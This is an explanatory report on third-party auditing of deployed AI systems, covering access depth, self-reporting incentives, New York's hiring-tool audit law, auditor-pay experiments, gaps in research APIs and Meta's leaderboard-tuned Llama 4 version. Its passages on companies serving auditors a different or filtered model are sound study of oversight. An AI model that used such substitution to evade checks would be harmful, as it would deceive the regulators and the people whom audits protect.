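# Third-party audit access to deployed AI systems: legal powers, data access and the limits of self-reporting

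## What auditors need to see, and who controls it

An AI audit checks an artificial intelligence system, or the company behind it, against stated criteria such as a discrimination law or the company's own safety commitments. Regulators and other outsiders want audits because the people affected by a system's errors usually cannot examine it themselves. Outsiders can get information about a system in three ways, each of which can mislead. They can rely on the company's own account, called a self-report. They can use an audit API, a programming interface that the company opens so auditors can send queries and receive answers. They can also gather evidence through channels the company does not control.

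### A hiring tool suspected of bias

Suppose a company sells software that scores job applications. Employers who use it shortlist 30% of the men who apply and 21% of the women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, below the four-fifths (80%) threshold that US regulators use as a rule of thumb for spotting discrimination. A regulator receives complaints but does not yet know any of these figures.

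The regulator first reads the company's report, which gives the ratio as 0.81. The company did not lie, but it guessed applicants' gender from their first names instead of asking, and it was wrong for one person in five. If equal numbers of men and women applied, a fifth of the people it counted as men are women, and a fifth of those it counted as women are men. These errors bring the two measured rates closer together, to 28.2% and 22.8%, and raise the ratio above 0.80.

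The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited developers of AI recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024. In *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), the ICO described tools that inferred gender and ethnicity from an application or even just a name, and judged such data too inaccurate for monitoring bias. According to *AI in recruitment* (2026), a legal commentary on the audits from Technology's Legal Edge, some vendors had also settled for accuracy "better than random", a threshold the ICO rejected. A vendor's statement that its tool passed an accuracy test may therefore mean very little without the pass mark.

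Next the regulator uses an audit API to submit 2,000 pairs of CVs, identical except for the first name and other signs of gender. The two scores in each pair match, which is decent evidence that the scoring model does not react to those signs. The test does not cover the software between the score and the shortlist, and so far the regulator has only the company's word that the API connects to the same model that employers use.

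Finally, the regulator collects shortlisting records from employers, asks applicants to state their own gender, and finds the ratio of 0.70. The records do not explain the ratio. The women may have applied with different qualifications, or the employers may have overridden the scores. In this story, the cause is a search option that lets recruiters filter the list by inferred gender. The ICO found features of that kind in real products, using design documents, system specifications and interviews with staff.

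### The system, the company and the auditor

A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output, such as a CV into a score. A deployed system is a model in real use, together with the instructions, filters, data and software around it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that testing a model on benchmark data gives only a narrow view of such a system, since a failure can just as easily start in data collection or in the way the parts fit together. The parts may also belong to different firms. If an employer rents a hiring tool from a vendor that built it on a third company's language model, an auditor may need access from all three, as *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) points out.

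A regulator is a public body that enforces the law. An auditor, which may be the regulator itself, examines the system or practices of the audited company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two activities within an audit. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true ("our ratio is 0.81"), while evaluation measures a property whether or not anyone has made a claim about it.

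In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) set out the three conventional types of audit. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own product. In a second-party audit, a contractual partner checks it, such as an employer testing a tool before buying it. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body does so. Many people still use the term "third-party audit" when the company picks and pays that body, but *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves it for organisations with no contract with the developer and classes hired auditors as second-party. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) goes further and counts a contractor's work as self-assessment if it lacks robust safeguards against conflicts of interest. In the broad and more usual sense, a third-party auditor is any person or body outside the company that checks it against stated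 criteria, whoever pays. A reader of an audit report therefore has to find out separately who paid for it.

### How deep the access goes

The labels "black box" and "white box" come from software testing. Their present use in AI auditing owes most to work from 2024, in which researchers argued that queries alone cannot support a rigorous audit. They also gave the name "outside-the-box" to the documents, code and data that surround a model. Applied to the hiring tool, the levels look like this:

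| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Whether matched CVs receive different scores | The reason, and how untested CVs would fare |
| Grey-box | Some signals from inside the model, or some records of its use | How close each applicant came to the cut-off | Most of the computation behind the score |
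| White-box | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (the values it computes on a given input) | Whether the model encodes gender although no CV states it | What recruiters do with the scores |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, training data, code, logs, conversations with staff | That a gender filter exists, who approved it and how often recruiters use it | Whether the running system matches the paperwork |

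Black-box testing can prove that a failure exists, but it cannot prove that none does, however many good outputs the auditor sees. If 3,000 randomly drawn applications produce no failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000, but only for applications drawn in the same way. That is enough for some questions. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that input and output data may suffice to examine unlawful discrimination. Slightly more access can reduce the number of queries needed. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), auditors who saw the model's raw scores needed about a third as many queries on one dataset as those who saw only yes or no.

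With white-box access, an auditor can train a small classifier, called a probe, to guess an applicant's gender from the model's activations. If a well-built probe fails, that is better evidence against gender bias in the model than any number of matched CVs. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about gender, though the model may not use it. The auditor can also calculate which change to a CV would move the score most, which a black-box tester has to search for, but neither this calculation nor the probe would uncover the recruiters' filter.

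Work from 2026 has refined the scheme but uses "grey-box" in two different senses. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it for limited access to a model's internals, such as the probabilities behind its words. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it for access to a deployed system's logs, system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) and the document stores it consults, but not the weights. In the hiring case, an auditor would probably find the filter with the second kind of access but not with the first. A report of "grey-box access" therefore means little unless the auditor lists what the access included.

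It is more useful to divide access into several dimensions than to rank it on a single scale. Charnock and colleagues split it into access to the model, information about the model, and time. They report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as adequate for most model evaluations, yet outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025. An auditor with the model's weights but only five working days may learn less than one who can only query the model but has more time. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* (2026) adds the auditor's own resources, namely the number of queries and the computing capacity of the auditing method. Brundage and colleagues also include information about the company, such as board minutes, escalation threads and records of how it allocates computing power.

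### Who controls the access, and who may publish

Depth of access describes how much an auditor could see, but not who decided that or who decides what the public is told. Debates about access often treat these three questions as one, although *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) had already separated the auditor's relation to the company from the auditor's level of access.

The party with the most at stake usually has the deepest access to the system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through a hypothetical incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer can check whether someone poisoned the training data. The firm can trace logs and tool calls but cannot inspect the model's internals. The outside regulator sees the harmful outputs and, unless the developer and the firm cooperate, has to infer the cause from the system's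 behaviour, with much less confidence. Vadlamani and colleagues are more optimistic and describe regulators as having grey-box or even white-box access. The two accounts differ largely because of legal powers, which laws such as the EU's AI Act give to some regulators over some systems.

Where no law compels access, auditors get it by contract, and the contract can set which version of the system they test, for how long and on what questions. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information, under terms that the public rarely sees. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes much the same practice. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes companies engaging assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals",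 which leaves the company to judge what is meaningful.

A company that controls which audits are published can undo the benefit of deeper ones. Suppose a deep audit catches a serious flaw 90% of the time and a shallow one catches it 75% of the time. A company with a flawed product commissions three deep audits and may publish whichever it likes. If the auditors err independently, there is a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) that at least one misses the flaw, and the company can publish that one. A single shallow audit that is published whatever it finds would miss the flaw 25% of the time, which serves the public slightly better. Real contracts are seldom so crude, but Brundage and colleagues are concerned enough to call for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

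HireVue, a vendor of hiring tools, engaged the consultancy ORCAA to audit its product. Raji and colleagues cite the conflicted reporting that followed as proof that consultants' work is open to manipulation when the company mediates publication. In the ICO's audits of hiring tools, vendors took part by consent and the regulator saw a good deal of their paperwork. The regulator, by contrast, wrote the findings itself, with an individual report for each vendor and a public summary of common themes. A job applicant can learn little about a particular tool from that summary. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, proposes that evaluators maximise transparency by default, which many contracts would not allow.

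Even an audit that the company does not control can leave a dispute unresolved. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, and argued that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future offenders more often than other defendants. The developer answered that the scores satisfied another definition of fairness, calibration, under which a given score should mean the same risk in every group. Deeper access would not have settled this dispute, which Vadlamani and colleagues use to show that analysts can reach opposite conclusions from the same data if nobody has set the criterion.

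### The dispute over access

Auditors argue that they cannot verify what they cannot see. Brundage and colleagues add that the staff who judge whether a product is safe enough work for a firm that wants to release it, and that companies in other industries have a poor record of assessing themselves. Several of these authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from more auditing. That is a reason to scrutinise how much access they ask for, but it does not weaken their argument about incentives.

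Companies object to giving auditors access on grounds of privacy, trade secrets, security and cost, and each objection has some merit. In the hiring case, someone must hold applicants' true gender or ethnicity to measure bias properly, but the ICO also criticised vendors for collecting more personal information than they needed. On trade secrets, Charnock and colleagues accept that an evaluator could work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returns, and that evaluators who serve several developers may carry know-how from one to another. On security, they accept that an evaluator could misuse a version of a model without its safety training, or leak methods that defeat its safeguards. They expect technical and contractual protections to contain most of these risks, but those protections take staff time that a company may not have. The Frontier Model Forum also points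 to the time and computing costs of repeating a company's tests, and to the scarcity of qualified assessors. It wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", with special protection for training data and model weights.

That principle restricts auditors less than it seems to. NTIA and Diakopoulos both hold that the access an auditor needs depends on the question. For the hiring tool, the regulator needs the filter settings and logs but not the weights, and a vendor would struggle to present a gender filter as a trade secret. Access is harder to settle when auditors assess the malign use of an advanced model. Commenters told NTIA that these auditors need the model's architecture and parameters, which a thief of the model would also have. Leaking these would do the most damage.

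The remaining dispute is over who decides what is necessary, and when. The regulator in the example first asked for scores. It had no reason to ask about filters until it saw the employers' records, which the vendor had no part in producing.

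## Self-reported compliance and auditors paid by the company

### Why regulators accept self-reports

Regulators rely on companies' own reports because reports are cheap and the company knows its product best. The vendor in the hiring example knows which features its tool has and which employers switch them on. A regulator could spend months finding that out and would probably still need the vendor's help.

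Kaplow and Shavell (1994) made an economic case for self-reporting in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. They modelled a system in which people who report their own harmful acts always pay a sanction, while people who stay silent pay only if the authorities catch them. They found two advantages over a system without self-reporting. The authorities save money because they need not detect people who have already come forward, and those people bear less risk because their sanction is certain.

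Self-reporting saves on detection only while companies that stay silent still run a real risk of being caught. Suppose a company that hides a violation has a 10% chance of paying a fine of 10 million, for an average cost of 1 million. If the regulator fines companies that confess slightly less than 1 million, confessing is cheaper. Violations cost companies about as much as before, and the regulator can focus its investigators on the companies that did not report. If the chance of detection falls to 1%, however, hiding a violation costs only 100,000 on average. No company that cares only about money will then confess if the fine for confessing is near 1 million, and a fine below 100,000 would deter very few violations.

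AI companies' reports also differ from those in Kaplow and Shavell's model, where parties admit to doing harm and the admission is believable because it costs them something. In a system card or a published safety framework, a company mostly says that it did what it should have done. Honest and dishonest companies can both easily say this, so it needs more checking than an admission of harm does.

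### When hiding a violation pays

For a company that weighs only money, hiding a violation pays when

saving > probability of detection × penalty.

The saving is what the company gains by not complying, such as the repair costs it avoids or the sales it keeps by not withdrawing a product. The table assumes a saving of 5 million and gives the probability of detection at which hiding non-compliance stops being profitable, again with illustrative figures.

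| Penalty if caught | Probability of detection at which hiding stops paying |
|---|---|
| 1 million | None: hiding pays even if detection is certain |
| 10 million | 50% |
| 100 million | 5% |
| 600 million | About 0.8% |

If the penalty were 1 million, better audits would not deter this company, because it could pay the fine every time and still gain 4 million. A penalty of 600 million would deter it even if the regulator caught only one violator in a hundred. Legislators can set large penalties by tying fines to a company's turnover, as the EU's AI Act does. Cities and small states often cannot do this, so they have to rely on a high chance of detection.

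The formula is crude. Customers may leave a company after a scandal, which adds to the penalty, and an employee may report the violation, which adds to the chance of detection. The formula also assumes that the company knows about the violation. In the hiring example, the vendor believed its ratio of 0.81 was correct. No fine could have made it report a problem it had not noticed, although the prospect of one might have made it measure more carefully.

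Self-reports can be incomplete even when nobody profits from the gaps. New York State's Comptroller audited how New York City agencies govern their use of AI. According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city relies on those agencies to report which AI tools they use, and some risk assessments are voluntary. Three years after the Comptroller first criticised the city's approach, the city still had no complete inventory of those tools.

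### What New York City requires of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 goes further than self-reporting by requiring independent audits of some hiring software. The city council passed it in 2021 and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Under the law, an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year (City of New York, *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2021). The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. Employment agencies have the same duties, but the vendors that build the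 tools do not.

In practice the employer decides whether its tool falls under the law. The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the city's rule limits this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. Whether a tool qualifies therefore depends on how the employer makes decisions, which outsiders cannot see. Suppose two employers use the same tool. One gives its score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, and the other does the reverse. Only the first needs an audit, unless the second also lets the score overrule the interviewer. Wright and colleagues found no formal mechanism in the law for challenging an employer's decision about whether its tool is covered.

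The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group to get an "impact ratio". Auditors do this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 48% of the men and 47% of the women, a ratio of 0.979. The only ratio below the four-fifths threshold is 0.789, for Native American women. The tool selected seven of the 17 applicants in that group, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rule allows auditors to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and this one makes up less than 1%. Leaving out such groups is statistically reasonable, but it means that audits often give no ratios for them. Employers in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected had omitted 20% of the ratios for this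 reason, mostly those of indigenous groups.

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss large differences among the highest scorers. If 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers and 140 of them are men, women get interviews at 43% of the men's rate. The required calculation would not detect this gap, though an auditor is free to add other calculations.

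The choice of data matters at least as much as the formula. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the enforcing agency's official guidance, bars auditors from using inferred demographic data, which would have ruled out the vendor's 0.81 in the hiring example. An employer without enough data of its own can use test data, for which the agency has set no requirements, or data pooled from several employers that use the same tool. Pooling can hide one employer's low ratio. If ten employers of equal size select men at the same rate, and nine have a ratio of 0.95 while the other has 0.70, the pooled ratio is about 0.93, and all ten can post it. An employer may also restrict its data to a particular period or region if the audit summary explains the choice.

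*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave several other decisions to the auditor, including how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. The law also sets no pass mark, and the agency's guidance confirms that an employer need not act on a bad result, although federal, state and city anti-discrimination laws still apply.

### Why a missing audit proves little

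In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the documents that the law requires, as a job seeker might. The students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures may not hold for employers such as warehouses or restaurants.

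The study found no posted audit for about 95% of the employers, but it does not show how many of them broke the law. An employer without a posted audit may not use a hiring tool, or may use one that it believes the law does not cover. It may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the audit somewhere hard to find or sent its notices by email, or it may have commissioned an audit and kept the results to itself. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider cannot tell which explanation applies to a given employer. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The share of covered employers that posted the required audit could be anywhere from about 5%, if the law covered all 391, to 100%, if it covered only the 18 that posted one.

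Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right, and one said that, to comply, it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. Another had posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8. Yet when Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed people in the auditing industry for *Auditing Work*, they heard that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths test. Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though it may have stopped using the tool. They say their data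 cannot prove that employers withhold bad audits. But the interviews make withholding the most likely explanation, and employers have a clear motive, since a federal regulator or a rejected applicant could use a posted ratio below 0.8 as evidence against them.

### How the city enforced the law

The motive to withhold an audit matters more because the city is unlikely to notice. In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

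The agency relied mostly on complaints, but these rarely reached it. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 hotline to report problems with hiring tools, the operators misdirected 75% of the calls. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Even a perfect hotline would have limited value, because applicants who have received no notice usually don't know that a tool was involved.

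Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells bias audits, also say that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified the 32 companies as employers with published audits. The agency's review therefore left out employers that had published no audit, where the more serious violations would be.

The sources disagree about whether the agency could have done more. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gives the agency no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that the agency can act without a complaint but seldom does. The Comptroller's reading looks more convincing, because the agency defended its approach by citing a lack of resources, not a lack of authority. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) adds that the agency's commissioner can issue subpoenas.

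These findings give rough numbers for the incentive formula. The law sets a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum for a missing audit at $547,500 a year. If the city catches one violation in 17, the expected penalty is about $32,000. That rate is only a guess based on the Comptroller's count, which includes unproven potential violations. For an employer that has posted nothing, the real chance of being caught was probably lower. Wright and colleagues note that a discrimination case can cost far more than even the maximum fine, so an employer with a bad audit may be better off hiding it.

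Enforcement may be improving. The agency agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Those it accepted include interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools. It refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Since then, the city has a new mayor, and the agency has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to head consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale reported in November 2026 that the agency had more money, more staff and a new research division, and advised companies to take stock of their automated hiring tools.

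### The Gujarat experiment

Even with better enforcement, the employer or its vendor would still choose and pay the auditor. New York's rule bars auditors who work for either company or have a financial stake in one, but the audit fee does not count as a stake. The agency does not approve auditors either. Under EU law, online platforms also choose and pay their own auditors.

The best evidence on whether it matters that companies pay their own auditors comes from pollution control in India. In the state of Gujarat, the more polluting industrial plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and agreed the fee. The state certified the auditors and limited how many plants each could audit, so the system already had some safeguards.

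In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative to auditors chosen and paid by the company. In a two-year field experiment, they randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of actually taking the measurements. Independent technical staff then re-measured the same pollutants at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched these re-checks.

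In the experiment, auditors whom the plants chose and paid under the old system tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%. Duflo and colleagues found that the new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants responded by modestly reducing their emissions, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish once it knew the truth.

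This is unusually strong evidence, because random assignment rules out the possibility that more honest plants chose more honest auditors. But the researchers changed who paid the auditors and introduced re-checks at the same time, so the evidence does not show which part of the new system made auditors more honest. Auditors who no longer needed to please a client might have become honest without re-checks, or re-checks might have been enough even if plants had kept paying. A government that copied only one of these changes could not be sure of getting the same result.

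### What carries over to AI

An AI auditor who wants to be hired again has the same reason to go easy on a client as a pollution auditor in Gujarat. The remedy would be simple to set up for hiring tools. A city could charge employers a fee, pool the money and assign auditors itself. Because Local Law 144 prescribes a formula, an official could repeat an auditor's calculation from the same records, much as the technical staff in Gujarat repeated a measurement.

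It is less clear whether AI auditors misreport as often. Nearly all of New York's published ratios met the 0.8 threshold, which resembles the emissions readings just below the limit. But the interviews suggest that employers withheld bad results, while the auditors in Gujarat wrote false ones. Assigning auditors at random would not stop employers from withholding honest reports. To prevent that, auditors would have to send their reports directly to the regulator, and New York has no central register of audits.

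The experiment also depended on a regulator that acted on what it learned and might punish the Gujarat plants for exceeding their emission limits. In New York, by contrast, an employer that posts a ratio of 0.6 has complied with Local Law 144, and any consequences have to come from other laws.

The largest difference between auditing emissions and auditing AI is measurement. Emissions have agreed units, and a second team with the right equipment can check a reading without the plant's help if it can get in. Most questions about an advanced AI model have no agreed measure, and the company may have updated the model by the time anyone repeats the test. Random assignment also needs a large supply of competent auditors. Many people can calculate an impact ratio, but the Frontier Model Forum already complains of a shortage of people qualified to assess the most capable models. If only four or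 five organisations can do the work, several will have past or hoped-for contracts with the company they are assigned to audit.

An auditor with no incentive to misreport may still lack the information needed for an accurate report. In Gujarat, auditors took their own samples at the plant, but Wright and colleagues note that employers in New York and the auditors they hire usually lack direct access to the vendor's software and training data. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central pool would leave them just as dependent on the data that vendors and employers hand over.

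### Audit-washing and the auditors' reply

Critics use the term "audit-washing" for audits that make a product look trustworthy without testing what matters about it. Every statement in such an audit can be true. In the hiring example, the test with 2,000 matched CVs was accurate, and the vendor could have advertised it while recruiters went on filtering out women. Wright and colleagues found a more obvious omission in a real report by the audit firm Holistic AI, which had audited a tool for the property company Lendlease. The report gave no impact ratios for race or ethnicity, which the law requires.

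Defenders of commercial auditing reply that auditors have a reputation to protect, that governments can accredit them and that clients or victims can sue them. Each of these can help, but less than it might seem.

For an auditor, losing its reputation works like the penalty in the incentive formula. Suppose an audit firm has 40 clients who each pay 50,000 a year. If a critical report would lose it one client and a scandal would lose it all 40, the firm makes more money by softening the report when the chance of exposure is below 2.5%, as it may well be if nobody re-checks audits. If a regulator repeated one audit in 20 and reliably caught the soft ones, an honest report would be more profitable. These figures are illustrative too, and they assume that clients would leave a firm known to be lenient. Some would leave because they want a report that regulators and customers believe, but others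 might prefer a lenient firm.

Accreditation keeps out incompetent auditors and gives the rest a licence that can be revoked. Gujarat certified its auditors, but they still misreported emissions on a large scale until somebody began checking their work.

Liability is also a weak check on auditors. Local Law 144 places its duties on employers and employment agencies, so an auditor who passes a biased tool has not breached them. A claimant could in principle sue for negligence, but would have to show that a competent auditor would have found the problem. That is difficult when the city has set no standard for test data or statistical significance. The client is best placed to sue but has little reason to if the report was lenient. A rejected applicant has more reason to sue but probably does not know that the audit exists.

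All three forms of discipline work only if someone can discover that an audit was wrong. In New York, that could be a city official who demands the hiring records behind a sample of posted audits and repeats the calculations. The official would still have to check that the records were complete, perhaps by asking some of the applicants.

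## Auditing through an interface the company supplies

A regulator that doubts a company's report can ask to test the system directly. If the system runs on the company's own servers, the company can provide an audit API. This gives the auditor far more evidence than a self-report, but the company still decides what to connect to the API.

### How an API audit works

In the hiring example, the regulator asks the vendor for access and specifies which version of the tool it wants to test, which inputs it will send, which outputs it needs and how many queries it will make. The vendor's engineers then build the interface. They may connect it to the live product, or to a separate copy so that test applications do not mix with real ones. The auditor submits a set of applications, records which ones the tool shortlists and calculates the ratio of women's to men's shortlisting rates.

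Suppose the tool shortlists 300 of 1,000 men and 246 of 1,000 women. The ratio of 0.82 passes the four-fifths test, but with so few applications the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.95. If the auditor sends 40,000 applications from each group and the rates stay the same, the range narrows to between 0.80 and 0.84. Typing 80,000 applications into a web form would take months, but a script can send them through an API in a day or so. The auditor can also send matched pairs of CVs, which are rare in real applicants' records. A second auditor can repeat the test with the same inputs if the company keeps the same version running.

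All of these results describe the answers that came through the interface, which may not be the answers users get. The engineers may have connected an old version by mistake, or left out a filter that the live product applies later. Or the company may have deliberately connected a fairer model than the one it sells, which is fairwashing. In each case the auditor would see the same discrepancy between the API's answers and the ones users get. To show deception, the auditor also needs evidence of what the company's staff knew, such as engineers' messages or code that treats the auditor's account differently. A discrepancy that flatters the company is only mildly suspicious, because staff are more likely to notice and fix mistakes that make their employer look bad.

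### Gaps in TikTok's research API

TikTok's research API, launched in 2023, supplies records about accounts and videos rather than decisions on test inputs. EU law gives some researchers a right to such data. Researchers can compare much of what the API returns with the public app, so the API's faults are unusually well documented.

In *Beyond the margin of error*, Pearson, Silver and colleagues (2025) compared the API with TikTok's website, using two teams with separate accounts, one for videos about tobacco and the other for videos about elections. In data from before July 2024, the API's view counts were regularly too low by a factor of a hundred or more. Some public videos were missing from the API. In *TikTok's Research API*, Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025) report that TikTok seems to have fixed the main problem in September 2024, but they found new gaps in their own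 tests the following spring.

Entrena-Serrano and colleagues started with about 260,000 videos from viewing histories that TikTok users had donated. The API at first returned nothing for 70,239 of them. The researchers checked these on TikTok itself and found that about 36% were no longer public, so the API had correctly omitted them. Others appeared when the researchers repeated their requests. They had requested videos in batches of 100, and a single deleted video could make the API omit public ones in the same batch. After the retries, about one in eight of the original videos were public on TikTok but missing from the API.

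Some of the missing videos came from Canada, which TikTok's documentation excludes. Almost 10,000 were advertisements. A few were TikTok's own announcements, including one with over 30 million views in which its chief executive responded to a proposed US ban. The researchers could not explain why about 15,000 others were missing. They sent examples to TikTok's API team but had seen no public explanation when they published. They state that they are not accusing the company of anything.

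That restraint seems right. The batch problem looks like an ordinary software fault, and the Canadian exclusion is a published rule. Leaving out the company's own political messages is harder to excuse, but it could result from a technical distinction between account types. The studies prove that the API was unreliable but leave open whether anyone at TikTok intended this.

An interface can also mislead when it works as documented. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, ran test accounts on TikTok and Instagram during election campaigns and collected more than 4,000 posts that the platforms showed them. The official research tools returned about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. For much of the study, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which alone excluded 49% of the Instagram posts. Meta has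 since lowered the threshold to 100 followers, which would exclude about 2%.

Deletions mattered more on TikTok, where 79% of the non-political posts but only 54% of the political ones were still online when Bekavac and Mayer last checked. A researcher who relied on the API would have missed nearly half of the political posts, perhaps including those that moderators had removed for breaking the rules. *WhichTok?* (2026), a comparison of three tools for collecting TikTok data, adds that the API works independently of user accounts, so its data do not reproduce any particular person's feed.

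The API can still be useful. Bai and Gu (2026) compared it with manual collection and found that it gave lower view counts and higher comment and share counts. They nonetheless value its scale, and they recommend using several methods together.

### The incomplete Facebook data

Researchers had a harder time checking data that Facebook supplied to Social Science One, a project that gave academics access to data on how people used the platform. The *Addendum to* an earlier research note describes data on views, clicks and shares for every link shared publicly at least 100 times since January 2017. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that the US figures covered only about half of Facebook's users. Facebook had left out users who engaged too little with political pages for it to detect their political leanings.

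Leaving out users who are not politically engaged could badly distort research on misinformation. Suppose that false stories make up 6% of the links that politically engaged users open and 2% of those that everyone else opens. If the two groups open equally many links, the true figure is 4%, but researchers with data on only the first group would find 6%. A larger sample from the same data would not correct the error, and it would make researchers more confident in the wrong figure.

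Feinberg reported in The Independent that researchers used the data for about two years without knowing of the flaw. According to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found it by comparing the data with a report on popular posts that Facebook had published in August 2021. The company blamed "a technical error". Nothing in these accounts contradicts that, and a company trying to deceive researchers would have been foolish to publish the figures that exposed the flaw. But no one who had only the research data could have told whether the omission was deliberate.

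### The Llama 4 leaderboard version

The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released in April 2025 was deliberately different from the one tested on LMArena's public leaderboard. LMArena, now called Arena, has people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick and, in the same sentence, attributed it to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model that Meta let people download. When the leaderboard tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

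The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the experimental version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, apparently because Meta had tuned it to win votes. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model for human preference. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid custom versions and that the model's name there included "Experimental".

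So Meta chose to submit a different model and partly disclosed it. It is less certain whether Meta meant to mislead people. Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. That is better evidence of intent than there is for TikTok or Facebook, but LeCun has also said that he had almost nothing to do with the company's language models by then.

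*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard and 16 more on the one for image tasks. Choosing the best result from so many tests can inflate a score even if every test is run honestly. If 27 equally good models each have a typical measurement error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

The leaderboard has since tightened its rules. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. The confirmation is another self-report, but outsiders can check it once the released model is available.

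### Why one interface cannot expose a consistent substitution

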